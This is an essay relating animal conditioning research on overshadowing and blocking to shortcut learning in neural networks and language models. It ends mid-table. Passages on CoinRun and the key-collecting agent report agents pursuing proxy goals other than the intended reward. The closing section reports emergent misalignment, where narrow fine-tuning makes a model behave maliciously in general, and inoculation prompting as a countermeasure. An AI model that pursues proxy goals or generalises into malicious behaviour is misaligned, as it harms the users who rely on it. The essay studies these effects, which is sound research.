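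The Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts that a few exceptions can have a large effect. If the coin and the end of the level are cues with saliences of 0.1 and 0.4, and the coin appears without the end on 2% of trials, the coin becomes the stronger cue after about 300 trials, about six of which are exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, probably memorised the exceptions to their simple feature and kept relying on it. CoinRun's many automatically generated levels make memorisation harder.

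Langosco and colleagues also found that a critic trained with the coin always at the end of the level predicted much more reward near the end than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

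### Overshadowing or ambiguity

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun task as underspecified. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training provided no evidence about which one mattered. This ambiguity is compatible with overshadowing, since the tone and light in the worked example were just as ambiguous. A theory of cue competition has to explain why a learner divides the credit one way rather than another. The actor and the critic learned different answers from the same levels.

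Demonstrating overshadowing would require an agent that learned about the coin without a competing cue. Agents trained with scattered coins come close, since they show that the coin is learnable. Compared with them, the standard agent seems to have learned very little about it. But scattering the coins also changes the task, because running to the end no longer guarantees a reward. A better control would leave the coin at the end of the route and remove the wall and other signs of the end. The experimenters could then move the coin and measure how much it raised the critic's prediction in each agent.

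Even in that experiment, the analogy with overshadowing would fit the critic better than the actor. An actor can learn to keep moving right without using any particular cue, so the coin may be competing partly with a habit. In the overshadowing experiments described earlier, cues competed with each other, and the outcome usually arrived whatever the animal did.

Another maze experiment looks more like ordinary cue competition. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Colour therefore had more influence than shape, though the experiment had no single-cue control for shape.

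*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels and then continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. The method's developers report that it learned to pursue the coin. If so, seeing that the coin was not always at the end of the level was enough to resolve the ambiguity. The agent may already have recognised the coin, or it may have learned to do so on the later levels.

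### What a brain-like learner would value

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, distinguishes how the brain's reinforcement learning works from what its reward function is in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*. He considers the second question much more important for safety. In CoinRun, however, the reward function was exactly what the designers intended, and the agents still learned to pursue something else. How the learner assigns credit, which is part of his first question, therefore matters too.

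Cue competition suggests that a brain-like learner that assigns value through a shared prediction error should come to value noticeable cues that reliably accompany reward, especially early ones, and may place little value on the reward's actual source. Langosco and colleagues make a similar prediction without appealing to conditioning. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that accompany the reward in training and are easier to detect or more frequent than the reward itself. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have.

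One of their experiments fits this expectation. An agent earned points by opening chests with keys, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys later outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Temporal-difference learning could produce this behaviour, because a key that raises the predicted reward works as a reward. But this would be value spreading to an earlier event, which doesn't require the key to reduce learning about the chest.

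The evidence for applying cue competition to brain-like learners is therefore indirect. Herrera and colleagues report that, in the rat experiments, a long enough gap before the shock turned overshadowing into potentiation, so a learner that closely resembled an animal might sometimes value the weaker cue more when it was trained with a stronger cue than when it was trained alone. Testing the prediction also requires an independent measure of salience.

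## Whether the neglected feature is unlearned or unused

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal responds weakly to an overshadowed cue because it never learned much about that cue, and later experience with the stronger cue alone cannot change this. To test this prediction, an experimenter can train rats on a light and a stronger tone together, then extinguish the tone by presenting it without the outcome until the rats stop responding to it. If the rats then respond more to the light, either they already knew more about it than they had shown, or the tone trials changed what they knew. Machine-learning researchers usually look for the neglected feature in the network's internal activity instead.

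### Extinguishing the stronger cue

Matzel, Schachtman and Miller reported in 1985 that extinguishing the stronger cue partly restored rats' fear of the weaker one. *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound* (Matzel, Shuster and Miller, 1987) describes that recovery as moderate. Extinguishing a different cue for the same shock did not produce it.

The 1987 experiment was designed to produce a fuller recovery. Two groups of rats received eight trials in which a ten-second tone ended with a foot shock and a flashing light accompanied the tone's last five seconds. One group then heard the tone 48 times without shock. A control group had learned about the light without the tone. Rats given only the compound training resumed drinking sooner with the light on than the controls did (p < 0.02), showing less fear of it, so the tone had overshadowed the light.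 Extinguishing the tone made the rats more afraid of the light (p < 0.03), and they no longer differed significantly from the controls. With about eight rats per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the recovery was complete.

Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, replicated the effect with 48 rats and a stricter comparison. The rats learned about two compounds, each with a stronger and a weaker cue. The experimenters then extinguished one of the stronger cues by presenting it 216 times without shock. Fear of the target, a weaker cue, recovered when they extinguished the stronger cue from the same compound but not when they extinguished the one from the other compound (p < 0.05 for the difference), so a long run of trials without shock was not enough by itself to restore the fear.

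A second experiment, with 96 rats, measured the same thing indirectly by playing a new sound just before the overshadowed cue, without a shock. Rats often come to fear a signal for something they already fear, but these rats feared the new sound much less than control rats did, unless the experimenters had first extinguished the stronger cue.

These results also count against generalization decrement, the drop in responding when the test situation differs from training. If that were the whole explanation, extinguishing the tone should have further reduced responding to the light, because some of the light's effect would have come from its resemblance to the compound.

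Two other findings also suggest that animals learn about the overshadowed cue. *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus* (1982) reports that rats became more afraid of an overshadowed light after seeing it outside the training chamber between training and test. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, presenting the light without shock could only have weakened that fear. Cole (1999), in *Recovery from one-trial overshadowing*, found recovery even after a single compound trial. This is evidence against psychologists' usual explanation of one-trial overshadowing, that the stronger cue distracts the animal from learning about the weaker one, because there would then have been little to recover.

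### Experiments without recovery

Experiments in other laboratories and with other procedures have often failed to produce the effect. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992), in *Extinction of the overshadowing CS after overshadowing in conditioned taste aversion*, looked for it in rats that drank one flavour, then another 40 minutes later, and then became ill from an injection. The second flavour overshadowed the first. Extinction clearly worked, since the rats' intake of the second flavour rose from 1.7 ml to 11 ml in the first experiment, but their aversion to the first flavour did not change. This failure is notable because Schachtman had co-authored the 1985 study.

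| Experiment | Compound trials | Extinction of the stronger cue | Response to the weaker cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matzel and colleagues, fear | 8 | 48 ten-second tones | Recovered |
| Denniston and colleagues, fear | 8 | 216 ten-second presentations | Recovered |
| Schachtman and colleagues, taste, first experiment | 1 | 5 five-minute drinks | No change |
| Schachtman and colleagues, taste, second experiment | 4 | 10 twenty-minute drinks | No change |

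When Schachtman and colleagues presented the two flavours together, extinguishing the aversion to one weakened the aversion to the other. A rat that tastes two flavours mixed together may associate them closely or treat them as one thing, so learning that one is safe makes the other seem safer too.

Denniston and colleagues discuss several failures to restore responding to the weaker cue in procedures other than taste aversion. In one series of seven experiments, extinguishing the stronger cue never restored responding to the weaker one and, by their account, reduced it. They note that those experiments did not control for generalization decrement, which would predict such a reduction, but concede that their own experiments did not either. Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres also found no recovery in 1999. Their stronger cue was a two-minute silence, produced by stopping a background noise and fan.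 The rats' fear of it tended to return after extinction, and if extinction was incomplete, the experiment was a poor test of recovery.

The amount of extinction may also matter. *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* reports that 200 extinction presentations weakened blocking when the experimenters gave both kinds of trial in one phase, while the usual two-phase procedure needed 800. But the amount of extinction can't explain every failure to find recovery, because Matzel and colleagues needed only 48 presentations. Recovery from overshadowing therefore occurs in some fear experiments, but no single condition yet explains when.

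### The comparator hypothesis

According to the comparator hypothesis, which Miller and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, cues compete at the test, not during learning. The animal learns about each cue separately, at a rate that depends on the cue's salience and its closeness in time to the outcome.

As Denniston and colleagues explain it, compound training produces three associations: between the light and the shock, between the light and the tone, and between the tone and the shock. When the light comes on alone, it brings the shock to mind directly, through the first association, and indirectly, through the other two. The animal compares these two expectations, and the stronger the indirect one, the less it responds. A simple version of the comparison is subtraction:

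response to the light = (light–shock) − (light–tone) × (tone–shock).

In the earlier worked example, three trials with each cue alone gave the tone a strength of 0.78 and the light 0.27. On this hypothesis, they would reach the same strengths when trained together. If the association between the tone and the light is 0.3, the response to the light is 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.04, and the response to the tone is 0.78 − 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.70. The light loses most of its effect even though the rat has learned as much about it as a control rat has. If the experimenter then extinguishes the tone, the subtracted term falls to zero and the response to the light rises to 0.27.

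The hypothesis also explains the redundancy effect, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts incorrectly. In the experiment by Jones and Pearce, sugar always followed X but followed Y only half the time, while A and B, the cues paired with them, were equally good predictors. The hypothesis therefore predicts a stronger response to X than to Y, which is what the experiment found. But it predicts that retraining A and Y should remove the rats' preference for B over X, and that preference remained, as described earlier.

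Matzel and colleagues found another difficulty. If cues compete through a comparison at the test, strengthening one after compound training should weaken the response to the other. They gave rats additional pairings of the overshadowed light with shock, then tested the tone, and found no weakening. They got the same result when the tone and light had started together. The subtraction formula predicts both effects, so it needs a further assumption to explain why rats show only one.

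### Learning about an absent cue

The rats may have learned about the light while the experimenter was extinguishing the tone, so recovery does not prove that they had learned much about the light during compound training.

In 1994, Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule in which a cue can gain strength while it is absent. Their rule gives an absent cue negative salience when a cue that used to accompany it is present, since the animal then has reason to expect both. The prediction error on an extinction trial is also negative, so multiplying the two gives a positive change, and the absent light gains strength.

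Suppose compound training has left the tone with a strength of 0.80 and the light with 0.20, as in the earlier example. The tone's salience is 0.4, and the absent light's is −0.1. On the first extinction trial, the error is −0.80, so the tone loses 0.32 and the light gains 0.08. By the time the tone has reached zero, the light has risen from 0.20 to 0.40. To recover completely, to 1, the light would need a negative salience as large as the tone's positive salience. This version therefore predicts partial recovery more naturally than complete recovery.

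In 1996, Dickinson and Burke made a similar prediction for a different reason. They proposed that two events become associated when an animal recalls them together. A tone presented alone brings both the light and the shock to mind, so each extinction trial strengthens the association between them.

These proposals are hard to distinguish from the comparator hypothesis in practice, because all of them predict that extinguishing the tone will restore responding to the light. In 1996, Williams tried to separate learning from retrieval by testing whether a blocked cue could itself block learning about a new cue. It could not, which he took as evidence that the animals had not learned about the blocked cue.

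Denniston and colleagues added a step to this design in their fourth experiment. After overshadowing training, they presented the overshadowed cue together with a new cue before the same outcome, a neutral event that acquired its meaning through pairing with shock. The overshadowed cue did not block the new one. But when they then extinguished the overshadowed cue's original partner, the rats responded less to the new cue, as though the overshadowed cue had blocked it.

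The comparator hypothesis can explain this result if the comparison affects which associations the animal can retrieve. Extinguishing the partner makes the overshadowed cue's association available again, and the animal can then weigh the new cue against it. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule has more difficulty, because the new cue had never accompanied the extinguished cue, so the new cue's strength should not have changed. This result is the best evidence that these rats had learned about the overshadowed cue during the original training, although it comes from the same laboratory as the comparator hypothesis.

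### Reading the core feature out of a network

For a network, researchers can inspect the internal activity directly. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a feature from that activity. To probe for a core feature, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights can no longer change.
2. Show it new pictures in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and record the activity of every unit in one layer.
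3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the core feature from a weighted sum of those activities.
4. Test the classifier on further pictures.

If the classifier does well, the core feature is linearly decodable from that layer.

Last-layer retraining applies the same steps to the last hidden layer, then replaces the network's final layer with the new classifier. A network that relied on the background of a picture can then start to rely on the bird, without any change to its earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this matched or beat methods that required far more computation on standard benchmarks. Retraining worked considerably better with pictures the network had not trained on than with pictures from the original training set.

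In the standard version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. A network trained on it classified only 73.8% correctly in the worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% when the birds were shown on grey. A network trained with uninformative backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey pictures. By this measure, the informative background reduced what the network learned about birds by one percentage point of accuracy.

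Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures with an easy digit above a harder image, such as a piece of clothing or a vehicle. A probe failed to identify the lower image with high accuracy only when that image was a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. When the digit was right in only 99% of the training pictures, a probe identified cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on the lower images alone. Even a few exceptions leave some error that the network can reduce by learning the core feature.

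Du found a clearer limit to last-layer retraining with pictures in which the digit always separated cats from dogs and cars from trucks. Retraining closed only about half of the gap to a network trained on the photographs alone. The retrained network still distinguished animals from vehicles in 97.6% of pictures, so more than nine in ten of its errors confused two animals or two vehicles, the distinctions that the digit had made unnecessary in training. Du suggests that the missing information was lost in the intermediate layers. It may instead never have entered them, as a shared prediction error would imply.

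### Where in the network the errors arise

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They trained one copy of a network on skewed data, in which a shortcut nearly always matched the label, and another on clean data, in which the same property did not help predict the label, then tested both on clean pictures. On Waterbirds, an 18-layer convolutional network had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. They aimed to divide the extra 16.1 percentage points among the layers.

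To do this, they split the network into six blocks and trained hybrids. In some hybrids, the early blocks learned from clean data and the later ones from skewed data. The more the errors fell when a block joined the clean part, the more that block had helped encode the shortcut. In other hybrids, the early blocks learned from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. The more the errors rose when a block joined the skewed part, the more that block had contributed to what they call forgetting the core feature. Both parts of each hybrid trained at the same time and for the same number of steps.

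| Part of the network | Share of shortcut encoding | Share of core-feature forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Second block | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Third block | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| Fourth block | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Fifth block | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| Final layer | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated this with four kinds of network and three datasets. Networks encoded a small watermark in earlier layers than they did the correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA. But the final layer always accounted for most of the forgetting, between 67% and 88% when the shortcut was very common.

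In their summary, networks first encode spurious features and then progressively forget core features. "First" and "then" refer to the order of the layers, from input to output. The experiment did not show that a network learns a core feature early in training and loses it later.

"Forgetting" in the final layer also removes no information about the core feature, because that layer only weights the features it receives. The hybrid used to measure the final layer's share of the damage differs from the skewed network only in that layer. In the Waterbirds example, training the final layer on clean data would reduce the error rate from 18.2% to about 7.4%. This agrees well with Kirichenko and colleagues, who also found that most of the damage lay in how the network weighted its features.

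The remaining third of the extra errors comes from earlier layers, which could have underlearned the neglected feature. In CelebA, the earlier layers' share was as low as 12% for one network. However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned much of what they represented about birds or faces before they saw the shortcut.

### How much of the activity a feature takes up

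A network can represent two features very unequally even when it has learned both perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary numbers. They trained one output to match a single number from the list, which is easy, and another to indicate whether the sum of four other numbers was odd or even, which is hard. The network eventually got both right on every new example.

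They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the examples fell into two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A reader of the plot could easily have concluded that the network ignored the hard one.

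Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy feature still dominated. A hard feature can also spread over more patterns of activity, because there are more ways to compute it. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant numbers and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in image and language networks, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them.

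These results do not show cue competition, because the two features varied independently and each had its own output, so learning the easy one could not reduce the error for the hard one. A shortcut taking up more of a network's activity than the core feature is therefore not evidence of overshadowing. The result may also explain why, in Hermann and Lampinen's earlier comparison, networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature resembled networks that used only the easy one.

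### What a probe cannot show

Some features can be decoded from a network before it has learned anything. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it. Similarly, in a pretrained network, the probe may find features learned during the earlier training. To show that a network learned a feature from a particular dataset, a researcher has to run the same probe on the network before training it on that dataset.

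Probes are also poor at measuring how strongly a network represents a feature. In the two-path network described earlier, the light ended with 1.6% of the associative strength it would have had alone. Yet the light has its own hidden unit, from which a probe can read it perfectly even before training. After training with the tone, that unit responds to the light about an eighth as strongly as in a network trained on the light alone. The probe offsets this with a larger weight on the unit, so its accuracy does not change unless there is noise.

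It is therefore worth keeping three findings apart:

- **The feature is decodable.** A probe can recover it from the network's activity. This was true of the clothing in Kirichenko and colleagues' pictures, although the networks' own answers followed the digit.
- **The network represents the feature as well as a single-cue control does.** In Du's experiment it did not, since even a retrained last layer fell 20 percentage points short of the control.
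- **The feature affects the output.** Changing it changes the network's logits. Du's original network used the photograph to choose between the two labels that the digit allowed, even though it had only partly learned to tell cats from dogs.

The second and third findings can also hold when a network performs poorly. On Waterbirds, networks represented the birds nearly as well as the control did and used them in their answers, but the background often had more influence on those answers.

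An overshadowing experiment measures how strongly a network's output responds to the core feature alone, compared with the output of a control network trained only on that feature. This is closer to the third finding, with a control added. A probe bypasses the output, so it can help explain overshadowing but can't establish that it occurred.

### An extinction test for networks

Last-layer retraining resembles recovery from overshadowing in that a neglected feature starts to control behaviour after training has ended. The essential difference is that retraining shows the network labelled examples of the core feature, whereas experimenters restore an animal's responding to the light without pairing the light with the outcome again. Under any of these theories, further pairings of the light with shock would make a rat more afraid of the light, so the increased fear would not be evidence that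 the rat had already learned about it.

None of the network experiments described so far extinguishes a shortcut and then retests the core feature. A researcher could train a network on both features, then continue training on examples where the shortcut appears alone and no longer predicts the label. The final step would be to measure the logits for the core feature alone. The control, as in Denniston and colleagues' experiment, would be a copy that received the same extra training on an unrelated feature.

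The simple networks described earlier predict that extinguishing the tone will not change the light's value, because an absent cue has a gradient of zero. The light stays at 0.20 in the one-layer network and at 0.016 in the network with a separate path for each cue.

If the cues share hidden units, extinguishing the tone should also weaken the light. Suppose a network with one layer of shared linear units starts from very small weights and learns to predict the outcome from the tone and light together, reaching strengths of 0.80 for the tone and 0.20 for the light. Extinguishing the tone reduces its weights into the hidden units, but it also reduces the weights from those units to the output, which the light's strength also depends on. By the time the tone's strength reaches zero, the light's has fallen to about 0.09.

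So gradient descent in these networks can reproduce the reduction that Schachtman and colleagues found when rats tasted two flavours together, but not the recovery that Matzel and Denniston found in fear conditioning. Larger networks with nonlinear units might behave differently. Recovery in a network would be hard to explain with a shared prediction error alone, because the weights would have to encode something like the association between the two cues that the comparator hypothesis and its rivals all rely on.

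## Conditioning procedures run on artificial learners

A few researchers have applied psychologists' procedures directly to artificial learners, for example by training one cue before adding another. In the most systematic of these studies, Qiao tested attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of a text when processing later parts.

### A memory written during a single input

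An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each item in its input: a key, a value and a query. The layer stores the value under the key, and a later item's query retrieves the values stored under similar keys. If an input pairs a tone with a shock and then presents the tone alone, the tone's query should match the earlier key and retrieve information about the shock.

In a simplified form called linear attention, everything the layer has stored sits in one table of numbers, M. An item with key k and value v changes the table by

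ΔM = kᵀv,

where kᵀv multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value. Presenting the key again returns kM. A variant called DeltaNet subtracts what the table already returns for that key and stores only the difference:

ΔM = ηkᵀ(v − kM).

This is the delta rule, and therefore the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The value v is the outcome, kM is the combined prediction of the cues present, and η is the learning rate. Plain linear attention has no error term, so it strengthens a cue whenever the outcome accompanies it, no matter how well other cues already predict the outcome. Qiao calls this a Hebbian rule.

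This learning happens on a different timescale from gradient starvation. The table starts empty and fills as the network reads a single input, while the network's weights stay fixed. Those weights determine the keys, values and queries, and they change only during training, by gradient descent. Qiao claims a match with conditioning only for the table. Blocking in the table therefore wouldn't explain why a network trained on Waterbirds relies on the background, because that reliance is stored in the weights.

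### Blocking in attention

Qiao's blocking procedure has the usual two phases, and a control in which an irrelevant cue replaces the first cue in the first phase. The blocking index is calculated by dividing the response to the second cue after blocking by the response to the same cue in the control, then subtracting the result from 1. An index of 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking.

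Part of the answer is algebra. Suppose the two cues have nothing in common and the compound is simply their sum. Under DeltaNet's rule, n trials with the first cue leave a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the original error. On every compound trial, the second cue then gains that fraction of what it would gain in the control, so the index is

1 − (1 − η)ⁿ,

regardless of how many compound trials follow. With η = 0.3 and eight trials, it is 0.942. Under the Hebbian rule it is exactly zero. Qiao separates such derived results from measured ones and points out that they are not evidence about trained networks.

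A trained network could behave differently, because it learns its own keys. Qiao trained small networks to recall which outcome went with which cue in lists of 4 to 16 random pairs. He then ran the blocking procedure on them, which was not used in training. The table gives the results for networks with one layer. "Decay" is linear attention with a memory table that fades over time. "Pearce-Hall" is a rule Qiao designed, in which a cue's learning rate rises after surprising outcomes.

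| Write rule | Simulated rule | Trained network, direct test | Trained network, summation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.942 | 0.084 ± 0.006 | 0.103 ± 0.013 |
| Pearce-Hall | 0.999 | 0.100 ± 0.007 | 0.123 ± 0.010 |
| Hebbian | 0.000 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.017 ± 0.024 |
| Decay | 0.000 | −0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.040 ± 0.014 |
| Softmax | 0.000 | not given | 0.014 ± 0.007 |

The two rules with an error term produced blocking, and the others produced little or none. But the effect in trained networks looks far smaller than the formula predicts. This may be partly because the direct test records only whether the output points in the outcome's direction, not how strong the output is. A cue with a tenth of the control's strength could still produce output in the right direction and score almost as well.

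Qiao added the summation test to get around this. It presents the second cue together with another cue that predicts a different outcome. If the second cue was blocked, the output should stay close to that other outcome. Otherwise it should be a mixture of the two. This test also separates the rules, but less cleanly, since the decay rule scored 0.040 even though it has no error term. In two-layer networks, the summation effect was 0.109 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for the Hebbian rule. The direct test gave the same order, but one of three runs accounted for most of DeltaNet's average.

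These results also show that competition during training doesn't guarantee competition in the memory a trained network uses. Gradient descent trained all of these networks, so the weights in each learned from a shared error, but only the networks with an error term in the write rule showed clear blocking within an input.

Softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, matches none of the conditioning rules exactly. It returns a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that sum to 1. In the simulated blocking procedure, every stored item has the same outcome, so the average is that outcome whichever cue the test presents, and the index has to be zero. The summation test is more informative because it involves two outcomes. Its result of 0.014 suggests softmax attention shows almost no blocking, at least in a network this small.

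Qiao's networks had at most two layers and represented each item with 128 numbers, and the tasks were artificial. Blocking also depended on how the experimenter encoded the cues. When Qiao rescaled the compound to the length of a single cue, DeltaNet's simulated index fell from 0.942 to 0.672.

### Unequal strengths without competition

Qiao also reports overshadowing in an appendix. One cue was three times as salient as the other, and the table compares the responses after compound training by dividing the response to the stronger cue by the response to the weaker one.

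| Write rule | Stronger cue ÷ weaker cue |
|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 3.12 |
| Hebbian | 3.04 |
| Decay | 3.04 |
| Pearce-Hall | 2.59 |
| Softmax | 1.00 |

Qiao concludes that every rule except softmax reproduces overshadowing at roughly the ratio of the cues' saliences. But he reports no single-cue control, and without one these ratios don't show overshadowing. Under the Hebbian rule, one cue can't affect what the network stores about another, as Qiao's blocking results confirm.

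The tone and light from the earlier worked example make the problem concrete. Without an error term, each trial adds 0.4 to the tone's strength and 0.1 to the light's, whether or not the other cue is present. After three trials:

| Rule | Tone, in compound | Light, in compound | Light, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.27 |
| Hebbian | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under both rules, the tone ends up four times as strong as the light. Only the last column reveals that the tone reduced learning about the light under the Rescorla-Wagner rule and had no effect under the Hebbian one. (The factor here is four, the square of the ratio of intensities, because the example tests each cue at the intensity it had in training. Qiao's ratios of about three suggest that he tested both cues at the same intensity.)

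Qiao interprets the small difference between the ratios 3.12 and 3.04 as a sign that the error term adds little to overshadowing. But the ratio couldn't have shown a larger contribution, because a shared error multiplies both cues' gains by the same amount and can shrink them drastically without changing their ratio. DeltaNet's rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so overshadowing follows from the algebra. Whether trained attention networks show overshadowing is still an open question.

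### Extinction within an input

The write rules differ even more in extinction. After Qiao repeatedly presented a trained cue without its outcome, one-layer DeltaNet networks lost 96% of their response to it, while Hebbian networks lost none. A Hebbian memory can't unlearn this way because storing an outcome of zero adds zero to the table.

In animals, an extinguished response often returns after a delay, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Two-layer DeltaNet networks at first seemed to do the same, regaining about 8% of the lost response. The recovery fell to 0.29% when Qiao added a control cue that was new to the network and tested only at input positions that had occurred in training. Most of the apparent recovery had come from the network's tendency to output the only outcome in the input, and from testing it at unfamiliar positions.

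Qiao retested the extinguished cue, whereas Matzel, Denniston and their colleagues extinguished one cue and tested its partner. Nobody seems to have tried the partner test with attention. Under DeltaNet's rule, extinguishing the tone would leave the response to the light unchanged as long as their keys were orthogonal.

Qiao used the Pearce-Hall rule to test whether a network benefits from learning rates that depend on each cue's history. He built a task for this test in which some cues had constantly changing outcomes and others had stable ones. The rule scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759, and the trained networks barely used the history-dependent rates. Softmax attention, the mechanism least like conditioning, scored highest at 0.805.

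### A recurrent network with a surprise signal

*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) provides a better demonstration of overshadowing, using a model of the brain's cortex. The model's artificial neurons have two compartments, like a common type of cortical cell. The outcome drives one compartment and the cue drives the other. Each neuron adjusts its connections until the cue alone makes it fire as it would for the outcome.

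The model represents two cues in separate groups of neurons. Each group produces its own expectation of the outcome, E₁ or E₂, and the model calculates surprise from their sum:

surprise = 1 − (E₁ + E₂).

Surprise sets the learning rate in both groups. When Vafidis and Rangel trained one cue alone for 100 trials, its expectation came close to 1. A second cue added afterwards gained almost no expectation, which is blocking. When both cues were present from the first trial, neither reached the level of a cue trained alone, and their expectations added up to about 1. Qiao's test lacked this comparison with single-cue training. Making one cue's input 1.2 times as strong consistently gave that cue a larger share.

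The mechanism differs slightly from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Each neuron's error is the difference between the firing that the outcome causes and the firing that its own cue predicts, so a neuron for the second cue still has a large error during blocking. It doesn't learn from that error because the shared surprise signal has reduced the learning rate to nearly zero. The model combines the separate errors of older theories with this shared signal, which switches learning on and off.

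That signal also limits the demonstration as evidence. Vafidis and Rangel built the summed expectation into the model, and the two groups of neurons can't affect each other in any other way, so competition was bound to follow. The model shows that a rule using information available at each connection, plus one broadcast signal, is enough for overshadowing, but not that networks develop such competition by themselves. Vafidis and Rangel also acknowledge that separate groups of neurons may be realistic for a sound and a light but less so for other cues that occur together.

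In another simulation, the outcome occurred on every trial, the first cue appeared on 80% of trials, and the second cue appeared only with the first. The second cue gained strength early and then lost all of it, even when it appeared on 87.5% of the trials with the first cue. For the same reason, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the rarer feature in the proof by Tachet des Combes and colleagues would also gain strength and then lose it all, whereas a classifier trained with cross-entropy would keep relying partly on that feature.

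### The Rescorla-Wagner rule and language models' context

In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the Rescorla-Wagner rule to language models that answer questions from a mixture of reliable and unreliable passages. GPT-4o's response quality fell by 23% when they added one piece of fake news to twenty accurate passages, and each additional unreliable passage had a smaller effect.

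Their version of the rule treats Vᵢ as the probability that the model bases its answer on passages of type i, and gives the other types a weight g:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − g × the sum of the other strengths).

Since the probabilities add up to 1 and λ is also 1, the other strengths sum to 1 − Vᵢ, and the bracket becomes (1 − g)(1 − Vᵢ). In the original rule g is 1, so the bracket is zero and nothing would ever change. With any smaller g, each type of passage has its own error, 1 − Vᵢ, much as in the theories that Rescorla and Wagner replaced. (The paper divides by 1 − g where the algebra calls for multiplication, but this doesn't alter the shape of the curve while g is constant.)

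The adapted rule therefore lacks the shared error that makes cues compete. One type of passage gains influence at the expense of another only because the probabilities must add up to 1. The rule predicts a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, which resembles the measured curve, but many formulas produce such curves. The experiment varied the mixture of passages but had no conditions equivalent to training a cue alone and training it in a compound.

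The test for "knowledge overshadowing" doesn't fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues count a condition in a question as overshadowed if deleting it barely changes the model's answer, but the same would happen if the model had never learned what the condition meant. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the competing statements share some words but lead to different answers, so they aren't competing to predict the same outcome.

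### Inoculation prompting

A method developed for the practical purpose of controlling what language models learn comes closer to a blocking experiment. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) often teaches unwanted habits along with the wanted ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reduced this by adding an instruction to show the unwanted habit to the training examples, then removing the instruction after training.

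In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later almost never answered in Spanish without that instruction, but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish.

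In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the faulty code gave no protection.

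Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training text less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This is very close to the Rescorla-Wagner explanation of blocking. The prompt is like the cue that already predicts the outcome, and the rest of the input is like the new cue. Both of Qiao's timescales are involved, since the prompt changes the model's predictions within the input and the smaller error then changes the weights less.

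One of their experiments almost has the two phases of a blocking procedure. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of those two sentences in front. "You are Bob" now reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though it hadn't before the first phase. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the reason is unclear.

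Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured whether such prompts reduce the error. They fine-tuned the same model on text with a malicious tone and had another model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They also tested preventative steering, which adds a fixed pattern associated with the trait to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards.

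| Added during training | Average loss on the text before training | "Evil" rating after training |
|---|---|---|
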